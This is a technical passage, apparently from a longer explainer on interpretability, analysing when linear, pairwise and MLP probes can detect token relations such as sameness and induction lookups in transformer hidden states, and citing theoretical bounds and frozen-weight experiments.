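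Two different high tokens also add up to more than t, so the probe gets all k(k − 1) ordered pairs of them wrong. It gets every pair of two low tokens right. Pairs with one high and one low token can go either way, but the probe can get all of them right if the low values are low enough, for example with f = 1 for high tokens, f = −2 for low tokens and t = 0. The best accuracy for a given k is therefore

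1/2 + (k/V − k(k − 1)/(V(V − 1)))/2

The expression in the outer brackets simplifies to k(V − k)/(V(V − 1)), which is largest when half the tokens are high. For even V, the ceiling is then 1/2 + V/(8(V − 1)).

With two tokens and k = 1, this gives 75%. With four tokens and k = 2, the probe gets two of the four "same" pairs and ten of the twelve "different" pairs right, which averages to 66.7% across the two classes. As the vocabulary grows, this average approaches 62.5%.

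| Vocabulary size V | Best additive score | Best symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 63.9% |
| 100 | 75% | 62.6% |
| Very large | 75% | 62.5% |

These upper limits hold for every embedding. If no linear function of a particular embedding can give half the tokens one value and the other half another, the limit for that embedding is lower.

### More projections and averages

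A natural response to a failing probe is to make it bigger. If the added part is another learned linear projection, nothing changes. Applying W₁ and then W₂ to a vector h gives

W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)h + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear map with a different matrix and a different constant. The score is still additive, however many projections the head contains. A projection to fewer dimensions can only narrow the choice of scores. The extra layer may change how quickly training converges, but it can't raise either ceiling.

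*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same fact through a measure of separation. It divides the spread of the examples within each class by the spread of all the examples, so a low ratio means well-separated classes. It proves that a stack of linear layers can't go below the lowest ratio that a single linear map can achieve. For balanced same-different pairs, this lowest ratio is 1, the worst possible value, because the joined vectors of the two classes have the same mean and every linear map keeps the two means equal.

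Averaging the two token vectors slightly lowers the ceiling, from 75% to the symmetric ceiling, because a linear readout of (u(x) + u(y))/2 has the form f(x) + f(y). The average discards the order of the tokens, which the ranking rule uses even though sameness doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the vectors instead keeps the order and the 75% ceiling.

### Where the proof stops

The proof requires a score that is additive and a decision that uses one threshold. A readout that breaks either condition may be able to compare the tokens. One way to see how is to look at the difference between the two totals in the proof:

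D(A, B) = s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)

A perfect readout with one threshold needs D to be positive for every two tokens. An additive score makes it zero.

#### Multiplying the two tokens

A pairwise probe has the score x^T W y, where x and y now stand for the token vectors. Suppose these vectors are one-hot, so each token has its own entry, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. If W is the identity matrix I, the score is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't, so a threshold of one half classifies every pair correctly.

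With a shared embedding, the pairwise score gives D(A, B) = (x_A − x_B)^T W (x_A − x_B) for any token vectors. If W = I, this is the squared distance between the two vectors, which is positive whenever they differ. A positive D is necessary for one threshold to work for all pairs, but it isn't sufficient, because a long vector can have a larger product with another token than a short vector has with itself. If all the vectors have length 1, one threshold does work, because x · y is 1 for identical vectors and less than 1 for all others.

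#### An MLP, or a second threshold

If f gives each token a distinct value, the difference d = f(x) − f(y) is zero exactly when the tokens match. "Different" pairs lie on both sides of zero, so no single threshold on d separates them from "same" pairs. An MLP can compute |d| with two ReLU units, since ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d|. If e is positive and smaller than |d| for every "different" pair, the score e − |d| is positive for every "same" pair and negative for every "different" pair.

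An MLP can also learn to do this from examples. Tong and Pehlevan trained one-hidden-layer networks on the same-different task, and with enough training symbols, the networks solved it for new symbols. In the networks whose hidden features changed most during training, the hidden units nearly matched the hand-built solution. Units that pushed the output toward "same" had parallel weights for the two symbols, and units that pushed it toward "different" had opposite weights, whose contributions cancel when the symbols match.

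A linear probe can get past the limit if the labels are chosen differently. Suppose it is trained with three classes, "first token ranks higher", "same" and "second token ranks higher", where the ranking follows f. The three scores can be d − e, 0 and −d − e. The middle score is the largest for a "same" pair, and one of the others is the largest for a "different" pair. Merging the two outer classes into "different" after training then gives a perfect same-different classifier. The three scores are additive, but choosing the largest and merging two classes amounts to using two thresholds.

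#### Dividing by the length

Normalisation is easier to overlook because many people think of it as harmless rescaling. Let e_x and e_y be the one-hot vectors of the two tokens, and suppose a hidden state contains their sum. If the tokens match, the sum is 2e_x, which has length 2. If they differ, the sum has two entries of 1 and length √2.

Before normalisation, the entries add up to 2 for both "same" and "different" pairs. After dividing the vector by its length, a "same" pair has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, and a "different" pair has two, each equal to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The entries then add up to 1 for every "same" pair and about 1.41 for every "different" pair. A linear readout with a weight of 1 on every entry and a threshold of 1.2 therefore separates them perfectly, for any vocabulary size.

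This works because the length depends on both tokens. Dividing each token's vector by its own length before joining them would not help, since that processes each token separately. Dividing a joined pair of one-hot vectors by the length of the joined vector would not help either, because that length is always √2.

Ni and colleagues use the same idea to solve XOR with linear maps and one division by length. They place the four inputs at the corners of a square and rotate it by 45°, so that the horizontal coordinate is proportional to the difference between the bits. They then set every vertical coordinate to 0.5 and divide each point by its length, which places it on a circle of radius 1. The vertical coordinate becomes 1 for the two inputs with matching bits and about 0.58 for the other two, so a threshold on it separates the classes.

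For a larger vocabulary, we can replace the difference between the bits with f(x) − f(y) and leave the rest of the construction unchanged. The vertical coordinate is largest when this difference is zero, so the construction doesn't need one-hot vectors.

Layer normalisation, which many transformers use, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling them. This breaks the simple one-hot example, because the centred entries always add up to zero and any other linear readout has an average score of zero for each label. Adding an entry with a constant value that differs from the mean makes the example work again, since rescaling makes that entry smaller for "same" pairs than for "different" ones. More generally, Ni and colleagues prove that suitable linear maps before and after layer normalisation can reproduce plain division by length in one fewer dimension. They also show that a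 network of linear maps and layer normalisation, with three units per layer and a number of layers that grows in proportion to m, can fit any two-class labelling of m examples.

Dividing each hidden state by its own length before training a linear probe adds a nonlinear step, so the probe may succeed where one trained on the original states could not. Standardising each feature with a mean and standard deviation taken from the whole dataset adds no nonlinearity, because it applies the same linear map to every example.

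### Fixed features with a trained linear output

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. The perceptrons of the 1950s and 1960s worked the same way. They computed simple yes-or-no features of an input, took a weighted sum of them and compared it with a threshold.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the order of a property as the smallest number k for which a weighted sum of features can decide the property when each feature depends on at most k input points. "At least one of these bits is 1" has order 1. XOR and its opposite, "these two bits are the same", have order 2.

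Their direct proof for sameness derives a contradiction from the four conditions on the weights and the threshold, much like the argument from equal totals above. They also gave a proof that generalises better. Swapping the two bits doesn't change the answer, so if any weights work, equal weights work too. The score then depends only on how many bits are 1, and it would have to go from positive to negative and back as that number rises from 0 to 2, which a linear function can't do.

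Sameness remains of order 2 for larger vocabularies. If each token has its own n-bit code, with bits aᵢ for the first token and bᵢ for the second, the sum of aᵢ + bᵢ − 2aᵢbᵢ over all n positions counts the bits that differ, so the tokens are the same exactly when the sum is below one half. Every term depends on at most two bits. Minsky and Papert proved that parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, has an order equal to the total number of input bits. They also showed that, when each feature checks whether all the bits in a group are 1, the weights for computing parity must grow exponentially with the size of the group.

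Minsky and Papert developed the theory in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their AND/OR theorem states that properties that are easy separately can be hard in combination. For example, "more points in region A than in region C" has order 1, and so does "more points in region B than in region C", but the order of their conjunction grows without limit as the regions grow. Bruce and Easdown found a gap in the proof in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (1992). The proof gave one pair of order-1 properties that is hard to combine with "and" and another that is hard to combine with "or", but it didn't show that a single pair could be hard to combine both ways. Bruce and Easdown closed the gap by proving a more general theorem.

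Same-different is a mild case of this. A linear probe can read both "the first token ranks at least as high as the second" and "the second ranks at least as high as the first", and the tokens are the same exactly when both are true.

#### Random features

The features in a perceptron can also be random nonlinear functions of the whole input. These features mix the two tokens before the linear readout, so the additive proof no longer applies. What a linear readout can compute from them depends on the task and the number of features.

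Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a limit on how well a weighted sum of random features can approximate a single ReLU unit applied to d Gaussian inputs. The features may come from a random network of any depth. For some target units with large weights, the sum can achieve a mean squared error of 1/50 or less only if the number of features multiplied by the largest weight in the sum is exponential in d. But ordinary gradient-based training of a single unit learns such targets easily.

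Their positive result is that random features can learn polynomials of low degree. Multiplying two token vectors entry by entry and adding the products is a polynomial of degree 2, so random features can learn to compare tokens this way. But the guarantee is far from practical. For degree 2, the number of hidden units in their theorem grows as the 48th power of d, though far fewer than this sufficient number may be enough.

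Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a limit for any fixed features, random or not. The task is to find the parity of k particular bits out of n, where k is odd and at most n/16. Suppose that there are N features with values between −1 and 1, and that the readout's weight vector has length at most B. For some choice of the k bits, the readout's hinge loss is at least

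1/2 − √N · B/(2^k · √2)

Hinge loss penalises any score that isn't at least 1 on the correct side, and a score of zero on every input has a loss of 1. With 4,096 features, B = 10 and k = 15, the bound is about 0.49. Bringing the bound close to zero requires exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. For k = 2, the bound would be negative for any realistic layer, so the formula gives no reason to expect a high loss on two bits.

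On the same data, gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns the parity, because the first step strengthens the weights on the k relevant bits. Daniely and Malach made this possible by designing the data so that the relevant bits are all equal in half the examples. This gives each relevant bit a correlation with the label that it would not have in uniformly random data.

#### Unseen pairs and unseen tokens

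A large set of fixed features can also let a linear readout memorise its training pairs without learning the relation. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses linear readouts of very wide random networks whose inputs combine separate components. These readouts can fit any training set, but on test inputs they can only add up values for the components and combinations that occurred in training. If only the individual tokens of a test pair occurred in training, and not the pair itself, the score is again a sum of one value per token. Such a probe could get every training pair right and still be subject to the 75% ceiling on balanced sets of new pairs.

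Tong and Pehlevan varied how much a network's hidden features change while it learns a same-different task. They found that a network whose features hardly change can still generalise to new symbols when the symbols are dense vectors, which overlap, instead of one-hot identities. However, their theory predicts that the number of training symbols this network needs may grow as the square of the vector dimension d, and d² is also the number of entries in a pairwise matrix W. When the features changed substantially, the network needed far fewer symbols, and the dimension made little difference to its accuracy.

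The limits for random features and parities apply to features chosen without knowledge of the target. Training a language model, however, may produce a feature for the relation that a probe is meant to detect, and a linear readout then needs only to pick out that feature.

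## Checking whether the layer could have computed the relation

A linear probe can pick out a comparison only if some component before the probed layer made the comparison and wrote the result. Before training a probe, a researcher can often tell from the network's architecture whether that was possible. This takes a few minutes with pen and paper, tracing which tokens' information could have reached the probed position, how many attention layers it passed through, and whether any component along the way could have combined it.

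### Tracing which tokens can reach a position

Before the first attention layer, a hidden state depends only on its own token and position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines this starting state as the sum of a word embedding and a position embedding. In Llama-type models, the starting state doesn't include position, which is instead applied to the queries and keys inside each attention head. MLPs and normalisation work on one position at a time, so only attention can bring in information from other tokens.

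In a GPT-type model, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions at every layer, so the state at position 5 never depends on the token at position 7. BERT and standard vision transformers have no such mask, so information from any token can reach any position in the first attention layer. Some language models also restrict each head to a window of the last w positions, so information from a token d positions back needs at least d/w attention layers to arrive.

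A layer's depth also limits which comparisons it can make. A head in the first attention layer computes each score from two starting states, so the score depends only on two tokens and their positions. The head can compare the current token with one earlier token, but it can't account for the earlier token's neighbours. From the second attention layer on, the earlier token's state may already contain information from other tokens.

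Suppose that the relation is whether the tokens at positions 3 and 7 match, in a GPT-type model without a window:

| Probed state | What it can contain about the match |
|---|---|
| Position 5, any layer | Nothing beyond what a guess at token 7 gives |
| Position 7, embedding | Token 7 only |
| Position 7, after the first attention layer | A comparison made by one head |
| Position 9, after the first attention layer | Copies of both tokens, or a comparison that several heads make jointly |
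| Position 9, after the first MLP | A comparison that the MLP makes from the copies |
| Position 9, after the second attention layer | A copy of the comparison made at position 7 |

The trace shows the most that the layer could have computed. If the layer could not have computed the relation, that is enough to explain a poor probe score, and a good score must come from the probe's other inputs or from unbalanced data. If the layer could have computed the relation, the network may still not have learned to do so.

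A quick experiment can back up the trace: changing the token at position 3, running the network again and checking whether the probed state changes. If the state is the same for every possible token at position 3, it contains no information about that token. If the state changes, information about the token has reached the probed position, though the network may not have compared the token with anything.

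### One head that computes "same"

With the right values, an attention head that compares two tokens can also write the result, without any help from an MLP. Take a sequence made up of a start token, a first token and a second token, and probe the hidden state of the second token. The head gives these scores:

- 10 to an earlier token that matches the current one
- 0 to an earlier token that doesn't match
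- 5 to the start token

With one-hot token embeddings, W_QK needs a 10 in each diagonal entry for an ordinary token and a 5 in each entry that pairs an ordinary query with the start token. The second token also matches itself, so the head has to exclude that token's position. Yang and colleagues describe a strict causal mask that does this. With position embeddings, the head can instead add a large negative score when the two positions are equal.

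The head's values carry the flag. W_OV writes 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for the start token, into an entry of the hidden state that nothing else uses. The number written there is therefore the attention weight on the first token:

same: e^10 / (e^10 + e^5) = 1/(1 + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.993

different: e^0 / (e^0 + e^5) = 1/(1 + e^5) ≈ 0.007

A linear probe with a weight of 1 on this entry and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every pair correctly, for any vocabulary size. The 75% ceiling doesn't apply because this entry is not an additive score. The head multiplied features of the two tokens to get an attention score and then applied a softmax.

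The head needs the start token because attention weights must sum to one. If the first token were the only available source, it would get a weight of 1 whether or not it matched. The start token receives the weight when there is no match. Excluding the head's own position is equally important. If the second token could attend to itself, the flag would be 0.997 for "same" and 0.993 for "different", and a probe would need a very precise threshold to separate them.

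When the same head is used to flag whether the current token has occurred earlier in a longer sequence, the small weights on non-matching tokens add up. With n earlier tokens and no match, the flag is n/(n + e^5), which is 0.40 for 100 tokens and 0.87 for 1,000, so a threshold of 0.5 eventually gives false positives. Yang and colleagues show that if the highest score exceeds all others by γ, the softmax weights differ by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total from weights placed entirely on the highest-scoring token. To keep this bound small, γ has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. Doubling all the scores in the example lowers the flag at 1,000 tokens to 0.04.

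#### A match that leaves no trace

Now change one number and give the start token a value of 1 as well. The scores and the attention pattern stay exactly as they were, with a weight of 0.993 on a matching first token and 0.007 on a non-matching one. But the head now writes

same: 0.993 × 1 + 0.007 × 1 = 1

different: 0.007 × 1 + 0.993 × 1 = 1

The second token's state is the same in both cases, so no probe of that state can recover the match. A probe that received the attention weights would get every pair right. The head computed the relation in its attention weights, but its value vectors did not carry the result into the second token's state.

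Exactly equal values are very unlikely in a trained network, which is why this example is compatible with the injectivity theorem. But nearly equal values can also make the relation hard to detect. If the start token's value is 0.99, the head writes 0.9999 for "same" and 0.9901 for "different". These outputs still distinguish the two cases, but variation from other components that write in the same direction could easily hide a difference of about 0.01.

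Researchers often inspect attention patterns as heat maps. A bright cell between two matching tokens shows that the head's score was high, but not that the layer encodes the match. Whether the match reaches the hidden state depends on how much the head's output changes when attention moves from one source to another, so checking this also requires looking at the values W_OV y.

### Looking up what followed an earlier copy

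The induction task involves a relation among three tokens. For each position, the answer is the token right after the most recent earlier copy of the current token. If there is no earlier copy, the answer is a special "none" symbol. Language models use this operation to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text, such as when they complete a name that appeared earlier.

Yang and colleagues work through the sequence A C A B D A C D C A. The last token is A, the most recent earlier A is at position 6, and C follows it, so the answer at position 10 is C. Two attention layers can find it as follows.

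| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Previous token, copied by layer 1 | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Does the copy match the final A? | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | – |

In layer 1, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies that token into a separate slot. Position 7 now holds "C, preceded by A". In layer 2, a head at position 10 compares its own token, A, with the copied token at every earlier position. Positions 2, 4 and 7 match. A small bonus for later positions gives position 7 the highest score, so the head copies the token there, which is C. The layer-2 head is called an induction head, though some papers use the name for the pair of heads.

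In the first layer, the head at position 10 cannot single out position 7, because the state at position 7 contains only C and its position, not the fact that an A came before. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), the task needs two layers because the answer token and the current token start out with no information in common.

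They also checked that training finds this solution. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs to label a query item from a list of item–label pairs, then worked out the mechanism from its weights. In the first layer, the largest attention scores linked each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the largest scores linked the query's token to the copied tokens. In a simplified version of the model, gradient descent could change only 19 independent quantities, and only three of them ended up large. These three made each label attend to the item before it, made the query attend to the label whose copied item matched, and sent the retrieved label to the output. Training only these three gave nearly the same learning curve.

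A linear probe at position 10 should therefore be able to read which token followed the previous occurrence of the current token only after the second attention layer. The first layer may already have moved weak copies of all ten tokens to that position, in which case the information is present but the model has not yet done the lookup.

### The cost of a lookup in one layer

The lookup needs two layers only in networks of reasonable size, because a large enough single layer can do it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a lower bound on the size of that layer in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension, p the number of bits of precision and n the sequence length. For a one-layer transformer to be right on every input, h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do the lookup with a fixed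 number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with log n, provided that the vocabulary has at most n tokens.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob has a number i between 1 and k and wants to know the bit fᵢ. Alice doesn't know i and may send Bob only one message. She must send at least k bits. With fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them at some position where they differ.

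Alice and Bob can write their problem as an induction task:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Bob sets eᵢ to "?" and every other e token to 0. The final "?" then has exactly one earlier copy, and the token after that copy is fᵢ, the bit Bob wants.

Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task. At the final position, each head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Every token adds a term to each sum, and in the first layer these terms depend only on the token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the terms for her tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). Bob adds his own terms and finishes the calculation. The message has at most C·h·m·p bits for some constant C, and it must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, which gives the bound.

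With a second layer, Alice can no longer compute her share alone, because after layer 1 the state at fᵢ can depend on the token before it, which only Bob has.

In the proof, Bob may apply any function to the state at the final position, so the bound covers any probe of that state as well as an MLP after the attention. If the layer is too small, then for some inputs the state at this precision doesn't contain the looked-up token, and a larger probe can't recover it. This doesn't conflict with the injectivity theorem, which treats hidden states as exact real numbers.

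For real models, though, the bound is loose. In a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, these multiply to about 147,000, so the bound does not rule out one-layer lookup in sequences of a few thousand tokens. The bound also concerns what some choice of weights could do, which is weak evidence of what training finds. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on induction but succeeded with two layers.

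Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a related limit that includes a minimum error rate. Their task is to compose two functions listed in the prompt. For example, the prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each mother, and the layer has to give the profession of John's mother. One attention layer with H heads, output dimension d and p bits of precision can't always answer correctly if H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n. If H(d + 1)p is half of n log₂ n, the layer gets at least one sixth of the questions wrong, averaged over all functions and queries. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers have the same weakness, but the theorem covers only one layer, and their evidence for deeper models is a few chatbot failures.

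### How many heads a comparison needs

Communication bounds combine the number of heads, the dimension and the precision, so they leave open whether more dimensions or finer precision could make up for having few heads. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that for some tasks no increase in dimension or precision is enough. Their model has one attention layer and no MLP. The input is a row of bits followed by a fixed query token, and the answer is a linear readout of the attention output at the query. With k heads, the model can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, whatever the dimension and precision.

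For two bits, odd parity means "different". So one head at a later position is not enough for a linear readout to determine whether two earlier bits match, but two heads are. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the query is the same for every input, so each score depends on only one bit. The matching head from the worked example avoids this limit because it sits at one of the two tokens being compared, so its score can depend on both.

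A single head's readout is a fraction s/d, where d is positive and both s and d are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit. The fraction is above a threshold θ exactly when s − θd is positive. Since s − θd is an additive score, the previous section's argument covers the one-head case.

The four-pair argument extends to k heads and k + 1 bits. The readout is then a sum of k such fractions. Multiplying it by all k denominators doesn't change its sign and leaves a sum of products, each with k factors. Each product can depend on at most k of the k + 1 bits, so there is at least one bit that doesn't affect it. We then add up the result over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd parity. Flipping the bit that doesn't affect a product changes the sign but not the product, so the terms cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the layer always gave the right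 answer, the total would be positive, so the layer must get at least one input wrong.

Two heads escape because a sum of two fractions can change direction. Let c be the number of 1s among the two bits. For k = 2, Rajaraman and colleagues' construction gives the score

1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

which is 0.375 for c = 0, about −0.042 for c = 1 and about 0.063 for c = 2. It is positive when the bits match and negative when they differ.

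A layer can need fewer heads when an MLP follows the attention. One head that gives both bits equal weight can write their average, which is 0, ½ or 1, and the MLP can then turn ½ into "different". The head-count limit therefore applies to a linear probe placed between the attention and the MLP, but not to one placed after the whole layer. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that a fixed one-layer transformer can't compute parity on long inputs, even with an MLP.

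The same cancellation limits repeated lookup. In the k-hop induction task, the network finds the previous copy of the current token, moves to the token after it, and does this k times. In "a d c a d a", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the "d" after the previous "a". The second goes from that "d" to the "c" after the earlier "d". Rajaraman and colleagues encode parity as a k-hop task and conclude that a single attention layer needs at least k heads for k hops. In known one-layer solutions, the number of heads grows exponentially with k, and nobody has yet closed the gap. For a single hop, the k-head bound requires just one head, so only the bound of Sanford and colleagues is informative.

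### Random attention that still finds matches

All these limits come from the architecture. Even when the architecture allows a relation, freezing some of the weights might prevent the layer from computing it. People who work with frozen features sometimes assume that a component with untrained weights can't contribute a learned comparison. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by training Llama-type transformers with different parts frozen at their random starting values.

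One variant, Frozen-QK, has fixed random query and key matrices, while the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs train as usual. Another, MixiT, has a fixed random attention pattern, so each position always receives the same mixture of positions, whatever tokens they hold. Everything in MixiT except the mixing weights is trainable, including the MLPs in later layers. A third, Frozen-MLP, keeps the MLPs at their random values and trains the attention. Dong and colleagues searched for good training settings for each model and task.

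Two of their tasks require looking up a token by its content. One is k-hop induction, for which they used five layers. The other is retrieval, in which the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must output that key's value.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
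| Modular addition | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.55% | – | 90.86% | 92.56% |

MixiT's low retrieval score still overstates how well it retrieves. The number of pairs is spread evenly from 1 to 30, so picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time.

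#### Why frozen queries and keys are enough

Freezing a random W_QK fixes the matrix in the attention score x^T W_QK y, but training can still change the hidden states x and y through the embeddings and earlier layers. The network can therefore learn hidden states that give the right pairs high scores under that matrix.

A small example shows that this is possible. Let R be the frozen random matrix, and suppose it has an inverse. If the current position holds a vector u for its token and earlier layers write R⁻¹u at a position with the same token, the score is u^T R R⁻¹u, the squared length of u. For two different tokens with perpendicular vectors, the score is zero. In a real head, W_QK has an inverse only on a smaller subspace, so the states have to be compared within that subspace, but the idea is the same.

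Dong and colleagues found the expected mechanism in a two-layer Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second retrieved the correct value. They also proved that one layer of attention with random frozen queries and keys, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem doesn't limit the number of heads, so it is compatible with the lower bounds for one layer.

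Freezing did reduce performance. As the number of pairs grew, Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the fully trained model's. On Wikipedia text, its log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.07, compared with 2.78 for the fully trained model and 3.73 for MixiT.

#### Why a fixed pattern can add but not look up

MixiT's attention pattern is fixed, so its attention output is linear in the hidden states. Retrieval needs attention weights that change with the input, because the position of the answer depends on the query. A fixed pattern can only provide a mixture of all the pairs, which the MLPs must then separate. This may work with one or two pairs, but Dong and colleagues report that MixiT's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of pairs rose.

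In modular addition, the network must compute (a + b) mod 599, with a and b in fixed positions, so the fixed mixture always brings both numbers to the output position and no component has to locate them. Trained embeddings can make the numbers easy to tell apart there, and a trained MLP can combine them. The toy head in the first section also had a fixed pattern. It always copied the first token to the second position, where the MLP compared the two. By the same reasoning, a network with random fixed attention should be able to learn whether two tokens in fixed positions are the same, although Dong and colleagues did not test that task.

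A transformer can check whether a string of parentheses is balanced by counting, without matching each closing bracket to its opening one. Yang and colleagues build a transformer that does this with uniform attention. The first layer averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, an MLP flags any position where the running total is negative, and the second layer collects the flags. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT's performance to test whether a task needs attention that adapts to the input. This is a good use for it, but a task that MixiT solves may still involve relations between tokens, as addition does.

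#### Frozen weights and uncomputed relations

Whether training can change a layer's weights doesn't determine whether its activations contain the relation. Frozen-QK performs the lookup with frozen attention matrices, while MixiT doesn't perform it, even though it has trained MLPs in every layer.

Even a network with far more of its weights frozen can compute something new. Dong and colleagues also tested a design by Zhong and Andreas in which only the embeddings and the output layer are trained and everything between them stays random. With two layers, it reached 100% on ten-digit addition. With 8 or 16 layers, it fell to about 23%, apparently because the random layers made the hidden states of different tokens increasingly alike. MixiT, which Dong and colleagues designed to avoid this collapse, stayed at 100% at all three depths. Adding layers to a frozen network can therefore hurt as well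 as help, for reasons unrelated to which relations the architecture allows.

The frozen networks in these experiments had embeddings that were trained together with the output, so the inputs could adapt to the random parts. When someone trains a head on a finished network, nothing before the head can adapt. If the features lack a comparison, the head must make the comparison itself or receive different features.

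A frozen network may already compute the comparison, because freezing a trained network doesn't change its activations. For example, after the second attention layer of a trained induction model, the final state contains the looked-up token whether or not the model is frozen, and a linear readout can find it.

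## Choosing a probe for a relation

Tracing the tokens shows which hidden states could contain a relation. To test whether one does, a researcher must choose which state or states to read and what formula the probe applies to them, and both choices affect what the probe's score means.

### Which states to read

In a GPT-type model, the second token's hidden state is the natural one to probe first, because no earlier position can hold a comparison of the two tokens. If a linear probe on this state alone scores well above 75% on balanced pairs, the network has probably moved information about the first token to the second token's position and combined it with information about the second. In BERT or a vision transformer, either token's state could hold the comparison.

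The network may also compute the relation at a later token. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They applied linear probes to the hidden state of the full stop, where earlier work had found that language models collect the content of a sentence. The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A failed probe is therefore worth trying at later positions before one draws conclusions from the failure.

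Joining the states of both tokens gives the probe both identities at every layer, including the embedding layer. This does little harm with a linear probe, which can't compare the two identities. A pairwise probe or an MLP can compare them, so a good score from either is much weaker evidence that the layer has computed the relation.

### What each formula can do unaided

Let x and y be the two hidden states, with d numbers each. The last column gives the best accuracy on a balanced same-different task when the states contain only one-hot token identities.

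| Readout | Score | Parameters | For d = 1,024 | Best accuracy from identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one state | w · y + b | d + 1 | 1,025 | 50% |
| Linear, two joined states | w₁ · x + w₂ · y + b | 2d + 1 | 2,049 | 75% |
| Linear, shared weights | w · x + w · y + b | d + 1 | 1,025 | about 62.5% |
| Pairwise, diagonal W | Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b | d + 1 | 1,025 | 100% |
| Pairwise, W of rank k | x^T W₁^T W₂ y + b | 2kd + 1 | 32,769 (k = 16) | 100% |
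| Pairwise, full W | x^T W y + b | d² + 1 | 1,048,577 | 100% |
| MLP, m hidden units | v · ReLU(Ux + Ty + c) + b | m(2d + 2) + 1 | 131,201 (m = 64) | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a probe can compute. The diagonal pairwise probe has half as many parameters as the linear probe on two joined states, but it can compare tokens, which the linear probe can't do. Even a pairwise probe of rank 2 can compare tokens by placing them at different angles around a circle and using the cosine of the angle between them as its score. The score is 1 only when the tokens match.

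A probe with a full W can memorise pairs of tokens as well as compare them. If the vocabulary has at most d tokens and their vectors are linearly independent, W can give every ordered pair its own score, so the probe can fit any labelling of the pairs, even a random one. Testing the probe on tokens that weren't in its training data detects this memorising, but not whether the probe is making a comparison that the layer hasn't computed, because W = I works for new one-hot tokens too.

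A pairwise probe can also miss something that a linear probe finds easily. Suppose the network has written a "same" flag into y. The pairwise score multiplies every number in y by numbers from x, so it can read the flag only if some combination of x's numbers stays constant across examples. Including the linear terms w₁ · x + w₂ · y in the score fixes this and adds only 2d parameters.

A researcher can train the same probe on features of the input to see how well it does on real data without the network's computation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for the Othello network, using input features that record who placed a disc where but not which discs have since been flipped. With black and white as labels, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.768 on these features and 0.745 on the hidden states, so the hidden states gave no advantage. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, it reached 0.808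 on the input features and 0.986 on the hidden states. For a relation between tokens, the corresponding check is to run the probe on the token embeddings.

### Do two image patches belong to the same object?

The most detailed comparison of probe families for a relation comes from vision. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph lie on the same object. In every pass through the data, they sampled 64 of each image's 1,369 patches and trained the probes on the resulting pairs.

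They compared a linear probe, a diagonal pairwise probe and pairwise probes with a fuller W, which they call quadratic. They also built two probes that classify each patch separately before comparing the two. One assigns each patch a list of probabilities over object classes such as "car" and scores the pair by p · q, where p and q are the two patches' lists. The other does the same with individual objects instead of classes.

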